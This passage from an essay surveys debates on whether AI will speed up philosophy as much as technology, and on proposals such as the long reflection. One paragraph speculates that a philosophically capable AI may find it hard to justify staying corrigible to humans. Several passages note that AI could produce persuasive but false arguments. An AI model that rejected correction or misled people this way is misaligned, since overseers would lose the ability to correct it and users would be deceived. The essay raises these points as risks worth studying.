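Dai's main argument was that philosophy has no *ground truth*, meaning no independent result to check an answer against. If an AI designs a better battery, engineers can build it and see whether it works, and even a simulation will reveal many mistakes. Nobody can run a comparable test on an argument about what people owe to future generations. Developers can therefore push AI very hard on technical work, because tests will expose its mistakes. If they push just as hard on philosophy, they may get arguments that merely sound right. People would therefore have to accept either a wider gap between technical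 and philosophical progress or a greater risk of being misled.

Shah replied that technology has a data problem too, since it often requires real-world experiments, which yield very little data. Philosophers mostly produce text, and a lot of it is on the internet, where an AI can learn from it. Dai guessed that there was at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing. Shah thought this difference just continued the existing imbalance between the two fields and gave no reason to expect AI to increase it.

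Shah put more weight on how developers were likely to build advanced AI. He thought that if it arrived soon, it would probably come from methods like those behind GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time, and that these methods resembled the way humans acquired their abilities. The resulting AI should then have strengths and weaknesses similar to ours, and speed up technology and philosophy about equally. The large supply of philosophical text might even lead it to speed up philosophy more. He also suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement there, but he called the intuitions behind this "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

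Dai accepted that AI might acquire philosophical ability in this way. Nobody understands why humans acquired it, so nobody can rule out that AI will too. But he thought relying on this was too risky. If human-level AI turns out to be bad at philosophy, it will be late to look for another plan. If it seems good at philosophy, people who don't understand philosophical reasoning won't know whether it is helping or misleading them. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position.

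He also granted the point about ground truth if developers train an AI directly on technical or philosophical work. But he suspected that there isn't enough data for that, and that an AI would have to build on human reasoning, as in iterated amplification. The lack of ground truth would then be a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, but it wouldn't clearly give technology an advantage.

Dai also argued that the economy invests far more in technology than in philosophy, and that AI developers may well do the same. This is harder to answer than the dispute about data, because it would hold even if philosophy were just as easy for an AI to learn as technology. Shah replied, in effect, that it was a reason for general pessimism and didn't favour one approach over another.

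Shah eventually admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter opinion, though he remained optimistic. He did offer one argument from history, that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has pushed people into situations where their values fail. But he immediately noticed that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we would have inherited those values and would still think that things had gone well.

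### Mapping every argument

The philosopher in the 2025 discussion, who had moved to full-time work on AI safety, developed Shah's hope into a more specific proposal. The philosopher had considered working on questions like those Dai lists, such as how an AI should weigh its users' conflicting preferences, but decided against it because they looked intractable. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, his attempt to settle the central questions of ethics, and convinced very few colleagues. In population ethics, which concerns how many people should exist and how well off they should be, proofs show that every possible answer has some unpleasant implication.

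The philosopher therefore preferred to wait for help from a corrigible AI assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wanted to act on. It could answer a question with every possible position, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, the objections to the replies, and so on. Human philosophers can spend a whole career working out one small part of this, and they make mistakes, so later philosophers can't fully trust even that part. An assistant that reliably worked out the rest would help enormously.

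Dai replied that the tree of arguments grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. Nobody knows how deep or wide the tree must be to settle a question, and it may become too large for anyone to read in time. Choosing which branches to explore takes judgment that the AI may lack. Even complete coverage wouldn't guarantee agreement, because philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. Meanwhile, AI would be speeding up technology and creating urgent new questions, so many people would be tempted to let it draw conclusions for them.

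The philosopher's own account of the field supports Dai here. Parfit failed to persuade others partly because their most basic intuitions differed from his, and neither side could see how to change the other's. A map of the arguments would usefully show exactly where the two sides disagree, but a user still wouldn't know which intuition to trust. The proposal works best for disputes that persist because somebody has overlooked an objection or made an error.

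The assistant would also have to be very good at philosophy while leaving every decision to people who are worse at it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the concern that such an AI may find it hard to justify being corrigible to them. A commenter thought this concern might rely too heavily on picturing AI systems as natural agents. Engineers might be able to build an assistant that can explain every argument against obeying people without being persuaded by any of them, but they shouldn't assume they will get one by default.

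### How good AI is at philosophy

There is still no good measure of AI's philosophical ability. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. This is a personal impression, but it gives some support to Shah's prediction that AI would pick up philosophy along with its other skills. It doesn't show whether the gap between AI's philosophical and technical abilities is growing, because that requires comparing progress in both.

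The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of his field offers a more theoretical reason for hope. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he regards philosophy as a science much like mathematics or computer science, and far less distinctive than many philosophers believe. If he is right, there is less reason to expect philosophy to fall behind as AI speeds up the other sciences. But during very rapid progress, even a small difference in pace could leave philosophy far behind. The comparison with mathematics also doesn't answer Dai's main argument, because mathematicians can check a proof and philosophers have nothing equivalent.

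Bentham's Bulldog discusses Carl Shulman's plan for choosing which AIs to trust on philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and forecasting, and rely on the best performers for philosophy. This plan responds directly to Dai and is probably the best response so far. Its weakness is that an AI could forecast very well and still start from the wrong moral intuitions, which testing its forecasts would not reveal.

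Another plan relies on the fact that people can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade an AI on the quality of its reasoning, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions. Once the AI was somewhat better at philosophy than they were, it would grade the next AI, which would grade the one after that, and so on. But an excellent Kantian and an excellent utilitarian might earn equally high marks at every step and never agree. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Dai for Forethought, has also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. After a few steps, the human philosophers could no longer check the grading and would have to trust the AI's judgment that the next one was wiser.

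## The long reflection and whether human reflection can be trusted

Christiano and Shah both leave many questions about value to people who will have more time and better help than anyone has now. The long reflection is a plan for giving them that time. MacAskill described it in an interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He began by noting that brilliant and sincere people have been badly wrong about morality. Aristotle spent his life on such questions and still defended slavery, on the grounds that some people could not have good things without it. MacAskill thought people today probably hold views just as bad, and that they should find out which ones before they settle other stars and take their mistakes with them.

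In MacAskill's picture, humanity first cuts the risk of extinction to almost nothing and becomes far more intelligent and knowledgeable. Then perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settles other star systems. If civilization lasts for billions of years, a debate of that length is like thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. MacAskill hoped that people who disagree about the ideal future could all support the debate, which would make it easier for them to coordinate. In another interview that year, he suggested it might take a million years. He thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AIs to supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment or handed it over very gradually.

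Ord gave the plan its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that humanity should reach *existential security*, then reflect, and only then set out to achieve its potential. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. Existential security means that this risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's arithmetic. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, but if it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

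The same figures show why Ord wants security first. At a constant risk of 1% per century, a reflection lasting 10,000 years would have only a 37% chance of reaching its end. The delay itself would lose far less of the future's value. Christiano once estimated the loss from waiting to settle space at about a billionth of that value per year, or about 0.001% over 10,000 years.

Ord guessed that the long reflection might take centuries or more, but expected ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue, as they did during the Renaissance. People would need to be confident about the broad direction before each step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, but they wouldn't have to answer every question before doing anything new. He suggested keeping as many options open as possible, with very high barriers around the worst ones. For example, future people might need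 a large supermajority to choose extinction, which would prevent it from happening by accident but still allow it in the unlikely case that they discovered it was for the best.

An interviewer suggested to Ord that the long reflection might look a lot like politics. Ord agreed that today's political debate falls far short of what he had in mind. He wanted conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who has power now.

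### Whether security can come first

Before the plan can begin, everyone with a lead in an important technology has to agree to give up the chance to exploit it, perhaps for a century or far longer, and nobody can be allowed to corrupt the people doing the reflecting. Dai had already listed such an agreement among his five routes to a good future, but he doubted it, partly because of competition.

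The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports a related objection. Some steps that would make humanity safe are hard to reverse, so people would have to make the decisions they meant to postpone. For example, they might prevent catastrophes with global policing that also stifles free thought, or might have to choose an AI's values early to avoid building a disastrous one.

Dai takes this further in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, where he argues that humanity can become secure only once it has mostly finished correcting its own flaws. Even if it had dealt with every other danger, people could still drift towards bad values they can't escape, or become overconfident and end the reflection too soon. Either would permanently destroy humanity's potential, which is what Ord means by an existential catastrophe.

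This seems right, and it means that Ord's first two phases overlap. People need some protection from pandemics and war before they can reflect for long, but they won't be secure while their own reasoning can still lead them into a trap. Keeping options open partly helps, because a society can recover from a bad idea if it hasn't yet acted on it irreversibly, but it helps less if people who accept the idea no longer want to keep their options open.

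### World government

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the plan more harshly in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He pointed out that many irreversible changes are the sum of small choices that people make at about the same time. Within a few decades, these choices can change a society so much that nobody could practically undo the result. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thought this much control would amount to world government.

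He also doubted that the reflection would end. After generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, people might come to think of such a world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever.

Ord wanted the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from ruining humanity's future. He did not ask for a single world state, which he thought could increase the risk of global totalitarianism. A defender of the long reflection added that people could still do anything minor, or anything they were already confident was good. But Hanson's argument is about minor things. Joining a social network was a minor decision for each person, but together those decisions changed how people argue over politics, and that change may be very hard to reverse. Values will keep drifting during the reflection if the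 rules allow such choices, and forbidding them would require someone to police everyday life.

One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* accepted that a permanent reflection was a real danger but still preferred it to some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity or economic pressure reshaping the values of emulated human minds. Hanson described a society of such minds in his book *The Age of Em*. A reply defending his view ranked even an unconstrained version of that society above an eternal reflection, so the two commenters disagreed partly about what kind of future is worth having. The first commenter also observed that most human societies have changed very slowly, which suggests that people could tolerate a long pause but also makes Hanson's fear that they would never end it more plausible.

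Another commenter thought the plan might be too slow to matter, because people will probably settle how AI turns out within a century or two. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog answers that it needn't be slow. Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. But once AI can do intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted thinking might achieve more than people could in a millennium. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a civilization that settled space a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery, and one that did it today might spread factory farming.

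A much shorter pause would be easier to agree on and enforce, but people would catch fewer of the mistakes they discover only by living with an idea. One reader of the essay objected that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain that nobody checks against the world is very likely to contain a serious error. Faster thinking makes the chain longer without giving people more time to check it.

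### Competition as a check on bad thinking

The stagnation criticism is about how a pause would affect thought. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), by the forum writer Larks, mainly responds to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). There, MacAskill wanted the reflection to last many centuries, with a wide variety of societies, rules against lying and brainwashing, and fairly free migration, because people's moves between societies are some evidence of which is better. He did not think faster economic growth or a higher birth rate showed that a society was morally superior, and he wanted to stop any culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest.

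Larks worried that these limits would remove much of what keeps people rational. A tribe with too many false beliefs can no longer hunt, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. Without such penalties, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe, make their believers look good or get dissenters punished. Larks thought this had already happened more in universities than in businesses. A society without growth would also give people more reason to fight over existing resources, since they couldn't all become richer, and moral arguments are useful in such fights.

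Migration might not be a good enough substitute. A society could attract people by living off its neighbours, or by raising no children and relying on immigrants from places that do. And if a country had to limit its population to avoid becoming too powerful, people could no longer show their preference by moving there. Larks concluded that humanity should reflect while it grows and spreads through space, rather than beforehand.

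Larks admitted that a ban on growth was only one way to read the proposal, and Ord's comparison with the Renaissance suggests that he had something livelier in mind. This makes the criticism weaker, but it still has some force. Competition can reward habits of clear thinking, as Larks says, but it can also reward conquest. Companies and armies have to be right about products and battles to succeed, but a society can be very good at both while treating some of its members appallingly.

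Dai had raised a similar worry with Christiano in 2021. Christiano's plan to let AIs compete while their owners think is a long reflection on a smaller scale, and Dai asked whether human deliberation had progressed so far only because of competition. He thought today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' living standards. He worried that if competition stopped, people might not know how to keep those standards from decaying.

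Dai suggested two ways standards of reasoning could decay. People use beliefs, like clothes, partly to signal something about themselves, so these standards may drift as randomly as fashions. New technology can also disrupt them without anyone intending it, and Dai thought cable news and social media had done so recently. As an example of how bad things had become, he mentioned someone whose judgment he had once trusted with much of his money, and who now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

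Christiano conceded that competition is an important check on deliberation and that removing it was scary, though on balance he was excited about doing so. He was often grateful that the world would eventually make some foolish practice obsolete, and he disliked the thought of waiting for people to give it up on their own. But he saw little evidence for widespread permanent backsliding, and Dai acknowledged having no direct evidence of it. Violence and insecure property had played an essential part in many of the historical cases Christiano could think of, and his plan was meant to protect people from both.

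Dai thought bad deliberation would probably reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second. He worried most that people would use AI to lock in a bad view before they had a chance to change their minds, so he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Neither man had much data behind his estimate, but Christiano's restriction is useful under either one, because people can recover from a foolish belief more easily if they haven't committed their AI to enforcing it permanently.

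He also hoped to keep some competition in safer forms, such as countries competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. This is close to MacAskill's idea about migration, and Larks's objections apply to it too.

### Slow and familiar change

Christiano expected technology to transform the world within 50 to 100 years, but he didn't want the people deliberating to change that fast. He wrote that the moral change people know and trust happens when many of them think and talk together, gradually revise their norms and raise new generations. He wanted this to continue among people who were less hungry and sick but still recognizably human. They could remove the things they disliked about themselves one at a time, and the ability to make somebody far more intelligent would be no reason to hurry.

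Changing slowly is probably the best answer to Dai's original worry about putting minds in situations they never evolved to handle. If people change slowly, they stay close to circumstances in which their judgment has been tested, and each generation can look at what the last one did. Christiano had imagined ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, but admitted in the discussion that even this much time might not be realistic.

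The comfort of such a life could also affect what people come to value. A reader of Larks's post pointed out that strong altruism often grows out of desperation about the state of the world. People who reflect after the worst problems have been solved may never form that kind of commitment. The reader thought anyone designing a period of reflection should know about this, but didn't claim that it would be better or worse.

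### When intuition and argument fail together

All these plans assume that people who think longer tend to think better. Shah gave a reason to believe this when he questioned Dai's analogy between people and image classifiers. People can reason explicitly and recognize the limits of their knowledge, so they should often notice when their intuitions are wrong in a strange situation. Explicit reasoning also works in environments nothing like the one humans evolved in.

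Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. He thought that, with enough time and friendly company, explicit reasoning might reach correct judgments, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it. In the meantime, both can be wrong in the same direction. Someone who badly wants a conclusion will feel that it's true and then find arguments for it. A person can also be so confident in either intuition or reasoning that it overrides the other. Even when people notice the confusion, they may not know what the safe choice is.

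These safeguards often protect people from manipulation by other people, but Dai doubted they would work against a much more powerful search for persuasive but false arguments. He asked whether anyone in machine learning had tried using different kinds of systems to check each other. Shah replied that pictures that fool one neural network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Shah added that some simpler methods, which compare a new picture with known examples, seem harder to fool.

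The reply counts somewhat against Shah's own optimism. Intuition and explicit reasoning differ more than two neural networks do, but they share a brain, a culture and a set of desires. The commenter who trusted gut instinct over grand theories was right that an instinct against killing can stop someone from acting on a terrible argument, but the instinct works only if the argument hasn't also changed how that person feels about the victims.

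### Whether reflection leads to agreement

MacAskill himself has become more doubtful about what reflection will achieve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a long reflection might be dangerous if today's values are the result of luck, since those values could be lost over another thousand years of change. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces influence what people believe.

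By 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse were using a random walk to explain why people's views might end up further apart. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they wrote that two people who start in the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but could be anywhere after a hundred miles. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both and can redesign their own minds, they will have to decide which goals to use them for.

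Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect that to be enough. Even two people who become classical utilitarians, and want to create as much happiness as possible, may disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. If morality is objective, the truth may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it. If it isn't, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions through reflection. Many people may not want to reflect at all, and may choose AI advisers the way politicians choose human ones, to help carry out a worldview they don't intend to question.

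Past moral progress gives only limited reason to trust human reflection. People today naturally approve of how values have changed, since they hold the values that resulted. Some of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and organized, which chickens on factory farms cannot do. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in trade. A minority that cares a great deal about one use of distant galaxies could bargain with people who care more about something else, and both could get most of what they want. A good outcome would then not require everyone to agree, but some people would still have to find the right values and keep enough power to bargain.

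In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a more general goal, which he calls viatopia. This is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of its features includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of open options, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

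This version avoids some of Hanson's objections because it doesn't require a fixed period in which nothing irreversible happens. Dai's objection still applies, because to know whether a society is on track, people have to recognize when better arguments are winning, and Dai doubts that they can do this reliably.

### The long self-correction

Dai, who wrote the 2021 post *Morality is Scary*, now thinks the phrase "long reflection" wrongly implies that people mostly need more time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that they also have to repair the faculties they think with. In practice, he writes, human morality is a kind of status game that in most places discourages careful philosophy and strategy. People also want power and rank, which not everyone can have, yet they rarely discuss these motives when they plan for humanity's future. They are easy to manipulate through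 flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical systems, and most of them don't realize how bad at philosophy they are.

If Dai is right about status, ten billion people could debate for ten thousand years and mostly compete to look virtuous. He still has some hope, because humans seem to have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, though he finds it mysterious how. He wants to preserve the conditions that allowed that progress and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

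Some readers questioned what the correction would aim at. One argued that any process of reflection is only a proxy for what a person truly values. The order in which someone reads history and philosophy may change their conclusions, and pursuing those conclusions to their limit could be disastrous. This reader suggested not pushing any set of values too hard and starting with changes that almost nobody opposes, such as ending poverty. Another replied that people don't have complete "true values" to discover. They have to make new values in unfamiliar situations, and there may be several legitimate ways to do so.

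The first reader's caution is useful even if the second reader is right. Someone who has to create part of their values can still regret creating them carelessly, and will find it easier to change course if they haven't yet rebuilt the universe to fit those values.

Ord also replied that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He had always pictured the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process through which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved moral views over thousands of years. He thought people might be able to do better than that process but was wary of formalizing it, because that could make it easier to get stuck. He also wanted to include scientific work on what is physically possible and what people would have to give up to follow each path.

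Dai was surprised that he and Ord agreed so much, since *The Precipice* had seemed to him far more optimistic. Ord said that his views had become sharper but hadn't really reversed, and that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of the flaws on Dai's list when he wrote the book. He was very sympathetic to Dai's position but not fully convinced, and he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

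The question is fair, because people have no better philosophers to compare themselves with. Dai could answer that philosophers still disagree about basic questions and that confident people often act on theories that fail, and that people can see both without a standard for good philosophy. That would justify caution about irreversible decisions, but it wouldn't show how much correction people need or how they would know when it was complete.

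Few of the people best trained to work on such questions currently do so. Dai once hoped that a significant fraction of philosophers would start working on AI safety of their own accord as advanced AI came visibly closer. He would like them to make the hard problems legible before trying to solve them.
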